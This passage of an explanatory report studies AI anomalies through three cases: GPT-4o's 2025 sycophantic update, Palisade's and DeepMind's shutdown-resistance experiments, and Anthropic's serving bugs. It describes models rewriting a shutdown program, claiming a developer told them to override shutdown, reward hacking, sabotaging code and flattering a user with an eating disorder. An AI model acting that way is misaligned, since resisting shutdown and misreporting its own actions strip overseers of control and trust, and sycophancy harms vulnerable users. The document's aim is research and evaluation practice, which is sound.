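Explanations drawn from weaker models may not hold for stronger ones. *Model Incrimination* reports that reward hacking is strategic in frontier models but not in weaker ones, so a record of innocent cases among weaker models would be a poor guide to frontier models. AISI found no overall trend in how much strategic features mattered as models became more capable, though it found some evidence that more capable models respond more to goal conflict. New kinds of failure also appear. A year after the blackmail results, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, described frontier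 models sabotaging code, assisting fraud, mislabelling, and coaching whistleblowers. The wording of one blackmail prompt does not explain any of these behaviours.

A capable model that intended harm would probably act where it had plausible deniability, as the forensics post points out. Its actions would look much like the ten in the table, and investigators who had learned from those ten to expect an innocent explanation would probably conclude, wrongly, that these actions were innocent too.

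## Testers' doubts before GPT-4o's flattering update

In April 2025, some OpenAI staff who tested a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, said it felt slightly off. OpenAI released the new version anyway because the company's measurements looked good. Four days later, OpenAI began withdrawing it because it flattered people and agreed with them far too readily, a fault known as *sycophancy*. The anomaly was only an impression, which OpenAI had to weigh against a large amount of favourable data.

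### The update and its withdrawal

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday staff could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night they changed its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

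Some of the flattery was comic. When a user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats a Bloomberg report of a more worrying case, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and ChatGPT wrote the affirmations they requested, celebrating hunger and dizziness. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also fuelled anger and urged people towards impulsive actions.

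The flattery came from training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. This is plausible, but OpenAI's posts describe no experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

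### What OpenAI knew before the launch

OpenAI had reviewed the update in several ways. Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, covered subjects such as maths, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. In an *A/B test*, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and habits with those of other users. The new version was the standout among a handful of finalists. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the users who received it preferred its responses and were more likely to come back daily.

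For the rest of the review, experienced staff talked to the model at length, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". OpenAI says some testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

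Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never became part of the formal test results. But the difference affects how strong the evidence was. "Slightly off" gives an investigator almost nothing to check, whereas "too eager to validate the user" is a hypothesis they could start testing right away.

No launch evaluation measured sycophancy, so OpenAI had no score to check the testers' doubts against. This gap was odd because OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI was working on such tests but had not yet added any to its launch process.

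OpenAI says it had to decide whether to withhold an update with good evaluations and A/B results solely because of its testers' subjective doubts. It launched the update because the users who tried the model had liked it. A week later, it said that this had been "the wrong call" and that the testers had noticed a problem its metrics had missed. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and had not mentioned the testers.

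### A passed test and an absent one

A test result is evidence about a fault only if the fault makes that result more or less likely. In terms of odds,

odds of a fault afterwards = odds before × (chance of the result with the fault ÷ chance of the result without it)

A flattering model can do maths about as well as any other, so passing a maths test hardly changes the odds that it has a flattery fault. The same is true of coding and most of the other offline evaluations. Fifty such passes would look reassuring in a launch report, but OpenAI would have learned almost nothing about flattery from them. People can easily conclude that there was no problem because no evaluation found one, but that conclusion is justified only if some evaluation would probably have found the problem.

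The A/B test was an even worse guide. Most people enjoy some flattery, so a model that flatters too much should do better than average with users. The update's success in the test was good evidence that people liked it, but also slight evidence that it flattered too much. OpenAI had also picked the most popular of several finalists, which favours whichever one flatters most effectively.

These invented figures show how the evidence might combine, assuming the results are independent of each other given whether the fault is present.

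| Evidence, in order | Chance of this if the update flatters too much | Chance of this if it does not | Probability of the fault afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 10% |
| Some testers are uneasy | 60% | 30% | 18% |
| The model passes general evaluations | 90% | 95% | 17% |
| Users prefer it in the A/B test | 80% | 50% | 25% |
| It then passes a sycophancy test | 20% | 95% | 7% |
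| Or it fails the sycophancy test | 80% | 5% | 84% |

The testers' unease is weak evidence because it only doubles the odds. With all the good results included, the probability is higher than it was with the unease alone. Only the test OpenAI didn't have would change the probability much in either direction.

Human impressions are vague partly because a person in conversation can react to anything, including faults with no name yet, while an evaluation measures only what somebody thought to measure. Impressions are therefore most useful where no metric exists. A good maths test that shows improvement should usually outweigh a tester's feeling that a model has become worse at maths. But if a tester dislikes the model's manner and nobody has measured that, there is no test result to outweigh the impression.

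Even a relevant test covers only the conditions it was run under. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

### Whether the doubts justified a test

ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. If a flattering update did an average of one cent's worth of avoidable harm to each of them, the total would be $5 million. Suppose also that a sycophancy test cost $50,000, including a short delay, and that withholding a sound update would waste $3 million. With the error rates in the table, the threshold formula in the first section shows that the test is worth running if the probability of the fault is above about 5%, and the probability given in the table is 25%.

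On the same figures, withholding the update without a test would make sense only above about 38%. OpenAI was between the two thresholds, so launching would have made sense if the update passed the test, and delaying if it failed. The company could have paid up to about $900,000 for the test and still come out ahead on average.

Checking the testers' doubts would probably have taken little work. By 30 April, five days after OpenAI finished the rollout, Thacker (2025) had published *Introducing the Glazing Score*, which presents a sycophancy benchmark that he and a friend built in response to the complaints ("glazing" is slang for flattery). They already knew what to look for, and a benchmark made in a few days may be crude. But even a crude test can detect a large change, and OpenAI's staff could compare the new version directly with the old one.

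It is less certain that a sycophancy test would have detected the problem in this update. Steven Adler, who had led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* that the company "hadn't run the right tests", but he also asked what a sycophancy test would have shown. Such a test would also have been of little use unless a failing result could stop the launch. OpenAI already had some evaluations of hallucination and deception, but it used them more to track progress than to block releases.

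The 10% starting figure may be too low for this case, because staff could have connected the testers' complaints in April with an earlier sign of the same fault. In March, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it.

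The harm is harder to estimate. The faulty version was in general use for only a few days, which limits the harm that testing it could have prevented. But the version that OpenAI restored, from late March, was also sycophantic. Altman said at the time that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go further back and lose the March version's gains in maths, science and coding. The two reporters also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of those people went to hospital and three died. These cases can't be attributed to the April update, and a chatbot's part in any one crisis is difficult to establish. But they suggest that one cent per user may be far too low an estimate of the harm from sycophancy that lasts for months.

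### The case for launching anyway

There is a reasonable defence of the original decision to release the update. Testers whose job is to find faults will find something odd about most new versions, and a company that withheld every version they disliked would release very little. Even on the table's mild assumptions, testers would be uneasy about 33 of every 100 updates, and only 6 of those would flatter too much. Blocking all 33 would stop 27 that did not have the fault.

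Some unease also reflects only personal taste. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, some users complained that the new model was colder and that they had lost a friend. A few experts may have different preferences from the public, and asking users is a sensible way to find out.

The testers also look better in hindsight. Their doubts became public because the update failed, and OpenAI has not published how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. Without that figure, people outside the company cannot tell how well such doubts predict a bad update.

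These are good arguments against withholding an update because of a vague doubt, but much weaker arguments against spending a few days finding out what the doubt is about. OpenAI describes a choice between launching and withholding the update, but it could also have asked the uneasy testers for examples, turned those into a hundred prompts, and had other staff compare the old and new answers without knowing which was which. If the answers had looked alike, the company could have launched with more confidence.

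### What changed afterwards

OpenAI said in May 2025 that it would add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process. It also committed to treating behaviour problems, including those of personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. Other planned changes included giving spot checks more weight, letting volunteers try some models early, and announcing even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

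OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the average sycophancy score on a fixed set of prompts fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the model that replaced it. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. However, OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. This makes a low score from a similar scorer weaker evidence of improvement, because a model can learn to satisfy a particular scorer while remaining sycophantic.

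In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, outside researchers Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues ran 56 conversations of 20 turns each, in which another AI model played a user drifting into delusion, conspiracy theories or pseudoscience. Research assistants graded every reply. On the ChatGPT website, GPT-5 showed about a third as much harmful behaviour as GPT-4o but still averaged nearly one sycophantic act per turn. The sample was small, the graders agreed only moderately, and the scenarios were much more fraught than ordinary use.

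The same audit shows that a model's test results can depend on how and when it is tested. Researchers usually test models through an API, a connection for software, because it is quicker than typing into a website. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as on the website. Through the API, GPT-5 showed about ten times more harmful than protective behaviour in August, but mostly protective behaviour in October. Kirgis and colleagues tested the same named model each time, so a pass in one month might not have held in the next.

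A model can also score better on sycophancy tests because it resists new information, even when that information is well supported. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that instructions telling models not to defer to users also made them less willing to accept well-supported information from other sources. The declines in deference and in acceptance of this information were closely correlated, at 0.87 for frontier models and 0.90 for open-weight ones. A team that tests only for sycophancy could therefore mistake this resistance for honesty.

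None of this shows whether the new launch process would catch the next unexpected fault. The goblin episode is mildly discouraging. OpenAI had promised to give personality more weight, but after it launched GPT-5.1 six months later, it was again users who complained that the model was overfamiliar.

A later method is more promising because it depends less on guessing which prompts will expose a problem. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026, OpenAI took real conversations with users' identifying details removed, had the new model write the final reply in each, and used software to label the results. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) says that OpenAI would have investigated further if the results had become substantially worse in the most safety-relevant categories. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found that the method's forecasts were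 generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

Realistic conversations can bring out a fault that nobody wrote a prompt for, but the labelling software still has to detect it. OpenAI tracked 20 categories of undesired behaviour and also searched for new kinds of misalignment. The safety evaluations in the GPT-5.4 card cover users' emotional reliance on the model but give no score for sycophancy, so a reader cannot tell whether the model passed a sycophancy test or was never tested for it.

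## Whether models resisted shutdown or misread instructions

In shutdown experiments in 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI agents, found that some models would disable a mechanism that was about to switch off their computer. Unlike the vague worry OpenAI's testers had before the GPT-4o launch, which they had no test to confirm, this was a striking test result, but it had several possible explanations.

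The forensics post discussed earlier lists this case as one of ten benign ones, based on a short investigation at Google DeepMind in which the behaviour disappeared once the instructions were clearer. The investigation was a very good quick check, but people still disagree about how much it settled.

### Palisade's experiments

Palisade gave each model a sandbox, a sealed-off computer in which it could type commands, and asked it to solve a series of simple maths problems, fetching each one with a command. Partway through, the model received a warning that fetching the next problem would shut the computer down. It could fetch the problem anyway and leave the series unfinished, or it could interfere with the shutdown, for instance by rewriting the small program that carried it out.

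When Palisade gave no instruction about shutdown, o3, then OpenAI's most capable model, sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, finds such high rates unsurprising because the models had a task to complete and no reason to think that a shutdown would do more than interrupt it.

More worryingly, three OpenAI models still sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in some runs after Palisade added the instruction "allow yourself to be shut down". According to an article about the tests in Kishor Alo, a Bengali magazine, codex-mini did so 12 times per 100 runs, o3 7 times and o4-mini once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time they had the instruction. Grok 3 and two Claude 4 models never resisted, with or without it.

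Critics replied that the instructions conflicted, since a model that shuts down can't finish its maths. Palisade therefore told the models to allow the shutdown "even if you have not completed the task". Codex-mini still prevented it in 47% of runs, up from 12%. The clearer wording probably didn't cause the increase, because Palisade had also changed the setup. Moving the instruction from the user's message to the system prompt had the largest effect.

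That effect is hard for the critics to explain. OpenAI trains its models to rank a developer's instructions above a user's, so the move should have made the priority clearer and reduced sabotage. Palisade had no explanation for the effect.

Palisade also asked models to repeat their instructions and explain what they had done. They often admitted the sabotage and said they had needed to finish. Some repeated the instruction correctly and then reported doing the opposite, and one claimed that the developer had told it to override the shutdown. A model that can repeat an instruction has at least registered it. But models' explanations of their own behaviour are unreliable, as the whistleblowing experiment with Kimi K2.5 showed, so these answers are weak evidence about what the models knew when they acted.

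### DeepMind's clearer instructions

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda led the follow-up, Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* They rebuilt the experiment from transcripts that Palisade had released and ran it on Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose chain of thought they could read. They also used a stricter measure, counting a model as compliant only if its next action after the warning was to fetch the next problem. Even listing the files in a folder counted as a failure. This is one reason their Gemini failed some tests of a kind that Palisade's Gemini had always passed.

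| What the researchers told Gemini, or changed | Share of 1,000 runs in which it complied |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| An advance instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| An instruction that allowing shutdown comes before everything else, and to keep fetching problems | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that the model would be wiped and replaced by a newer one | 100% |
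| The original instructions, but with the shutdown after the maths was finished | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions, over 500 runs each.

Gemini's chain of thought suggested why it had failed before. In the 16% of runs where it had an advance instruction and did not comply, it consistently wrote that it had to finish its main task or avoid losing its progress. In 89% of those runs it also considered whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge, compared with 33% of non-compliant runs without the advance instruction. Google DeepMind doesn't report how often Gemini considered this when it complied. Gemini may have done so just as often, so the 89% doesn't show that the thought caused the failures.

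Some failures were attempts to obey. Gemini occasionally stopped issuing commands because it thought this was how to accept a shutdown. The clearer instructions corrected that misunderstanding and also stated the priority, so stating the priority can't account for all of the rise from 84% to 100%.

### What the check could distinguish

A *discriminating test* is one for which rival explanations predict different results. Another hundred transcripts of sabotage would not have helped much here, because a model that misread the instruction and one acting to preserve itself might both disable the shutdown program. Rewriting the instruction was more useful because only the model that had misread it should then stop disabling the program. It also took only a few new sentences and some automated runs.

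A third possible explanation, besides confusion and a wish to survive, is that a model understands it should allow the shutdown but still puts finishing its task first. The three explanations predict different behaviour, at least if the motive is strong.

| Explanation | Shutdown after the task is finished | Instructions clearly put shutdown first |
|---|---|---|
| The model is unsure which instruction comes first | Complies | Complies |
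| The model puts its task above its instructions | Complies | Still resists in some runs |
| The model wants to survive | Resists | Still resists in some runs |

The test with the shutdown after the maths is good evidence against a strong wish to survive. A model with such a wish would have as much reason to resist after finishing its work as during it, and none of the three models resisted after finishing. But this test can't distinguish confusion from excessive attachment to the task, because neither gives a model a reason to resist once the task is done. Only the test with clearer instructions can distinguish them, and its results favoured confusion in all three models.

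The warning about being wiped and replaced is less informative than it looks, because DeepMind added it only to instructions that already produced full compliance. Palisade had used less explicit instructions with a similar warning, that models would "never run again", and resistance rose substantially in every model it tested. The two results are compatible if a threat to the model matters only when the instructions leave some room for resistance. Palisade cautioned that its warning was particularly unrealistic and that models had probably recognised it as fiction.

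Perfect compliance in testing also doesn't rule out rare failures. If a model resists in 0.3% of runs, there is about a 5% chance of seeing no resistance in 1,000 runs. With 500 runs, the chance is the same for a model that resists 0.6% of the time.

How much the check should change anyone's mind depends on how likely a model with a real survival drive would be to obey a clear instruction. Suppose a team initially puts the chance of such a drive at 20%, and a merely confused model would comply fully with clear instructions 90% of the time. If a model with a survival drive would comply fully only 20% of the time, seeing full compliance lowers the team's estimate to about 5%. If it would comply fully 60% of the time, perhaps because its training to obey is stronger than the drive, the estimate falls only to about 14%. These figures are invented, but people who agree about everything DeepMind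 observed can still disagree about how often a model with a survival drive would comply.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda wrote that their results did not rule out a mild preference for self-preservation, and that the experiment was too sensitive to wording to measure one. They regarded the behaviour as a legitimate concern about accidents, in which neither the user nor the model intends harm.

### The resistance that remained

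Palisade's later paper, *Shutdown resistance in large language models* (2025), covered 13 models. Thorstad reports that the three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs when they weren't instructed to allow it. A user instruction to allow it reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when Palisade clarified that the shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, and to 2% when Palisade added that this "should take priority over literally any other instruction".

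DeepMind's explanation fits the last drop well, but it fits the 67% less easily, because the instruction already covered Grok 4's exact situation and most people would not call it ambiguous. Grok 4 may have treated the whole thing as a puzzle, as Gemini seems to have done, or it may have understood the instruction and given it less weight than the maths. DeepMind did not test its own wording on Grok 4, so its result can't show which of these happened.

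The position of the instruction mattered for Grok 4 too. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that the model's resistance rose from 93% to 97% under stricter instructions. News Ghana's *Advanced AI Systems Display Self Preservation Tendencies* adds that the 97% came from tests with the instruction in the system prompt, so the increase doesn't show that clearer wording made Grok 4 more defiant. The finding is still odd, for the same reason as the earlier one with OpenAI's models.

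DeepMind tried Palisade's clearer prompts in its own version of the experiment, and they worked less well than DeepMind's. Both sets of prompts greatly increased compliance, which DeepMind took as evidence against a strong survival drive. In October 2025, Palisade replied to its critics that neither ambiguous instructions nor a survival drive could fully explain the models' behaviour. It thought the most likely cause was reinforcement learning, which may teach some models to prioritise completing tasks over following instructions carefully, but it said this needed further work.

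The two teams therefore agree more than much of the press coverage suggests. Neither thinks a survival drive is the best explanation, and both think the models were trying to finish the maths. They disagree about whether "ambiguous instructions" adequately describes what went wrong.

### Later tests

Independent replication has been small-scale. In a one-week project published by BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, a participant ran Palisade's code on o4-mini, using a system prompt that told the model to allow shutdown. The model resisted in about 15 of 100 runs, compared with 23.4% of 1,000 runs in Palisade's paper. When the participant adapted DeepMind's wording to the same environment, the model resisted in none of another 100 runs.

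This confirms that the behaviour is real and that DeepMind's wording also works in Palisade's own environment, but it covers only one model, which DeepMind had already tested.

In February 2026, Palisade Research demonstrated shutdown resistance in an AI-controlled robot. Explicit instructions to allow the shutdown made resistance less common in simulated trials but did not eliminate it. This is weak evidence that the resistance isn't confined to one unusual maths test, though the same organisation designed both experiments.

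Fortune (2026) describes a University of California study in which models acted to protect other models from shutdown. The researchers suggested that the models might be imitating human loyalty, or might be generally averse to harming other agents. The study doesn't replicate Palisade's work, because the behaviour is different, but an attachment to maths problems would not obviously explain what these models did.

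### Whether a benign explanation closes the case

People who consider the matter largely settled note that one sentence changed the behaviour almost completely, and argue that a model with a firm goal of its own should be harder to redirect. Thorstad adds that the test involved no significant harm, that a single study of a single task can't support broad conclusions, and that most of the remaining resistance came from one model out of thirteen. He suggests that the results for the other twelve might be evidence against widespread resistance.

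The opposing view starts from *instrumental convergence*, the idea that some intermediate aims, such as staying switched on, help with almost any goal. In the discussion below Google DeepMind's post, one commenter argued that the test with the clearer instruction showed only that the models, for now, gave more weight to an explicit instruction, not that they lacked this sort of reasoning. An instruction about shutdown would not stop a model from, say, reporting its user to the government, and nobody can write an instruction for every harmful shortcut in advance.

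Another participant distinguished between narrow and general self-preservation. In the narrow kind, a model resists shutdown because it would prevent the particular task the model has been given. In the general kind, training has left the model with a lasting aim to survive in any context. The participant thought the experiments showed the narrow kind at most, which would be much easier to manage because a developer could write limits into the system prompt that override the task. The commenter who had raised instrumental convergence replied that a model without any lasting aim to survive could still work out afresh in each session that survival was useful, and would then be just as dangerous.

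Much of this depends on whether general instructions work. One commenter asked whether telling the model that its real goal was to obey the user's intent would stop the sabotage. Both sides expected that it would not. The more sceptical side thought a prompt would have to name the unwanted behaviour explicitly, while the other side thought the model could not tell what the user intended in such a strange situation. Running the experiment with a general instruction would take little effort, but on its own it would not settle the argument, because both sides predict the same result. It would distinguish between the two views if the researchers also made the situation ordinary enough for the user's intent to be obvious.

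They also disagreed about how strange the original behaviour was. One person compared it to hiding your pen during a maths quiz after being told to let anyone take it, which few people would do. A member of the DeepMind team compared it instead to an escape room, where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game early and the player naturally assumes this is part of the puzzle. The escape room comparison fairly describes Gemini's reasoning in many runs. It is less reassuring about agents at work, because they also get unexpected messages and have to decide whether to take them seriously.

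If confusion is the whole explanation, the follow-up should be small. Developers should settle on a clear standard instruction about shutdown and test it on each new model, starting with Grok 4, which is missing from DeepMind's results. If a model still resists, they should read its chain of thought. A long investigation into survival instincts would not be worthwhile, because this experiment gives little reason to think models have them.

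More tests of the same prompt will not show whether its wording merely hid a wider tendency. Researchers would need instructions that nobody had tuned to the experiment, as well as unfamiliar tasks and shutdown mechanisms. They could also give a model its goal through training instead of a written request, which the DeepMind team member expected to make shutdown resistance stronger. Palisade Research has observed that behavioural research on AI mostly produces existence proofs, which show that a model can behave in some way but give less insight into when and why. It planned to vary prompts, environments and model versions systematically in 2026.

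DeepMind's explanation justifies dropping the claim that these experiments revealed a will to survive, but operators still can't assume that an agent will stop when a user tells it to in ordinary words. They need to know how often agents fail to stop under the instructions that people actually write. In Palisade's tests, that rate ranged from zero to well over half, depending on the model.

If, as Palisade suspects, training rewards a model for finishing tasks whatever its instructions say, the same fault could lead it to skip a code review or exceed its permissions outside shutdown tests, much as the Nerdy reward spread mentions of goblins into unrelated answers. A developer could check by comparing a model's behaviour before and after reinforcement learning, both on shutdown instructions and on others that get in the way of a task. Depending on the result, the developer could then change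 the rewards. Outside researchers can do some of this work on models whose weights are public, but they would need cooperation from OpenAI to study o3 or from xAI to study Grok 4.

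## The bugs behind Claude's degraded answers in 2025

In August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models began complaining that the answers had got worse. Anthropic had no test as simple as rewriting an instruction, which is how Google DeepMind could test its explanation of the shutdown results. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), its engineers eventually found three separate bugs in the systems that run the models.

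The explanation was mundane, but the bugs did a lot of damage. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during the period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server and got a worse answer. The last fix reached customers more than six weeks after the first bug appeared.

### Three faults in one month

On 5 August, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 began going to the wrong servers. Anthropic had set those servers up for an upcoming feature that would let the model read much longer inputs, and they gave worse answers to ordinary requests. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers misdirected many more, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

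On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured some servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The error occasionally made very unlikely words look likely. The answer to a question in English might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and code might contain obvious syntax errors. The problem affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The remaining bug was in how the software selects the next word. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next *token*, a word or part of a word, and the software then draws one at random. To avoid nonsense, it draws only from the most probable tokens, which together have perhaps 99% of the total probability. Anthropic's software found these tokens with a fast approximate search that should have made errors only among the least likely ones. Sometimes the search dropped the most likely token, so the software might have been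 unable to choose "Paris" to complete "The capital of France is".

Anthropic had seen a similar symptom in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August 2025, its engineers traced that symptom to a mismatch in numerical precision, which could make two parts of the calculation produce different answers for the most likely token. They corrected the mismatch on 26 August and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the root cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a second cause, the faulty search.

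The search fault was also erratic. The same prompt might work once and fail the next time, and the result could depend on whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic confirmed the fault in Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on 4 September. It reversed the change for Opus 3 on 12 September, after noticing user reports consistent with the fault. It never reproduced the fault in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too. This was sensible, because such an erratic fault could still have been present and reversing the change had little downside.

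### Why the complaints did not stand out

Anthropic says the early reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. Some users say almost any new version is worse. The AI Downside's *‘Absolutely Horrendous’* (2026) contains many such complaints from the two days in which Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, along with replies defending the model. *Codex is rapidly degrading*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, includes posts from people who think the company's coding agent has become less capable and from people whose software has frozen.

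Such complaints don't always have one large cause. Tibo (2025) reported in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that OpenAI's Codex team had investigated claims of steady decline and found no conclusive large issue, only several smaller ones and some shifts in behaviour. The team apparently missed a fault. According to the developer johnzfitch in *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, it shipped on 1 October, before the team published its findings, and was still there when johnzfitch reported its cause in January 2026.

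The total number of complaints is a poor way to detect a small fault. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model answers a million requests a day and users give a thumbs-down to 1% of the answers, or 10,000. If a faulty server handles 0.8% of requests and doubles their rate of thumbs-downs, the total rises to 10,080, which is within ordinary daily variation. But the server's 8,000 answers would receive about 160 thumbs-downs instead of the expected 80, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. It therefore helps to break complaints down by server, model and hardware before deciding that they are noise, and nobody has to read a conversation to do this.

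A complaint's content can also matter more than the number of people who make it. Users complain that Claude has got worse whether or not there is a fault. Thai characters in an English answer are very hard to explain without a fault, so a handful of such reports would justify a check.

Anthropic's evaluations didn't detect the decline either, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. The routing fault would have been hard to detect with evaluations anyway. Even if every misrouted answer had been wrong, a fault in 0.8% of requests would have lowered a test score by less than one percentage point. On a 500-question test where a model scores about 70%, two runs with different questions often differ by 3 points by chance. A test that never passed through the faulty routing would have shown no drop from it.

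Users' experiences also varied widely. Once a request had gone to a wrong server, later messages in the conversation were likely to go there too, so one person could get bad answers repeatedly while a colleague noticed nothing. Customers who used Claude through other companies' cloud services were much less exposed. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, and neither service had the corrupted output or the faulty search.

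Anthropic's privacy rules slowed the investigation further. They limit when engineers can read users' conversations, especially ones that users have not submitted as feedback. This is a good protection, but it meant engineers often could not see the answers people were complaining about.

Faults that produce error messages are much easier to notice than faults that make answers slightly worse, because software can count failed requests automatically, while a slightly worse answer still looks like a success. When failed requests rose in 2026, Anthropic announced a fix six minutes after its first public message, according to its incident notice *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026).

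### How overlapping faults hide one another

By the end of August, all three faults were active, and none of them could explain all the complaints.

| Suspected cause | Complaints it would not explain |
|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Thai characters in answers, or problems with Opus and Haiku models |
| Corrupted output | Anything before 25 August, or problems with Haiku 3.5 |
| Faulty word selection | Anything before 25 August, or problems on Amazon's service |
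| Ordinary grumbling | Thai characters in answers |

An engineer who correctly suspected the routing could reasonably have dropped the idea after hearing about the Thai characters, which the routing didn't explain. The usual search for one cause that fits all the evidence works badly here because the complaints had several causes. It is better to group the complaints by symptom, date and model, and look for a cause for each group.

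Fixes are hard to judge for the same reason. When Anthropic ended the corruption on 2 September, requests were still going to the wrong servers, so complaints would have continued and the fix might have seemed to fail. Similarly, in the Kimi K2.5 whistleblowing experiment, some factors had no visible effect until researchers removed stronger ones. After a fix, it is sensible to check whether the particular symptom has stopped. If the Thai characters disappear, the fix has worked, even if users are still unhappy.

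The opposite mistake is to stop looking after finding something. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a log of public updates on the incident, shows that the company diagnosed the problem in stages. On 9 September, it announced that it had resolved two bugs but was still monitoring for problems, including those reported with Opus 4.1. Three days later, it added Opus 3 to the list of affected models. The first announcement was also somewhat premature, since the routing fix did not reach all of Anthropic's own platform until 16 September, according to the postmortem.

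### Why a probable bug can deserve investigation

If an anomaly is probably a bug, a dangerous motive is less likely, but the bug may still be doing a lot of harm. Extending the threshold formula from the first section keeps the two apart. Let *p₁* be the chance of a dangerous motive and *L₁* the loss that finding it would avert, and let *p₂* and *L₂* be the same for a bug. If *d* is the chance that an investigation finds whichever cause is present, the expected gain is

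d × (p₁ × L₁ + p₂ × L₂)

Evidence that rules out a motive removes the first term but may increase the second by more, which makes an investigation more worthwhile. Suppose a team thinks there is a 1% chance of a motive that could cost $10 million, a 30% chance of a bug that could cost $2 million, and a 69% chance that nothing is wrong. With *d* at 0.5, an investigation has an expected gain of $350,000. Then somebody finds foreign characters in the answers. The team rules out a motive and raises the chance of a bug to 95%, so the expected gain rises to $950,000.

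This holds only if the bug does significant harm, and many don't. But the likely cause should mostly affect who investigates and how, for example, whether the team needs someone who understands chips or someone who can interpret a chain of thought.

Some innocent faults do more damage than a decline in quality. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files. These few reports justified an investigation because the harm was severe. OpenAI found that the deletions usually happened when the model tried to redirect the setting that identifies the user's home folder and accidentally deleted the folder itself, which Sottiaux called "an honest mistake". They happened most often when users had given the model full access without a sandbox, so the investigation also showed which protection would help.

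The programmer Willison (2025) thinks the bugs somewhat damaged Anthropic's reputation for reliability. They may also have misled researchers, since anyone who tested Claude for odd behaviour in late August could have seen corrupted code in its answers and mistaken it for carelessness, or even sabotage.

### Similar delays in 2026

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguished working systems from broken ones, and said it would run quality checks continuously on the systems serving users. It also added a test for unexpected characters before deployment and promised tools for investigating user reports without weakening privacy.

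Six months later, users complained about Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again identified three overlapping causes. Anthropic had lowered the default "effort" setting, which controls how much the model reasons, to shorten waiting times. Another change was meant to clear old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic had also told the model to keep its final responses within 100 words unless a task needed more, which hurt its coding.

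| Fault or change | Introduced | First fix or reversal | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
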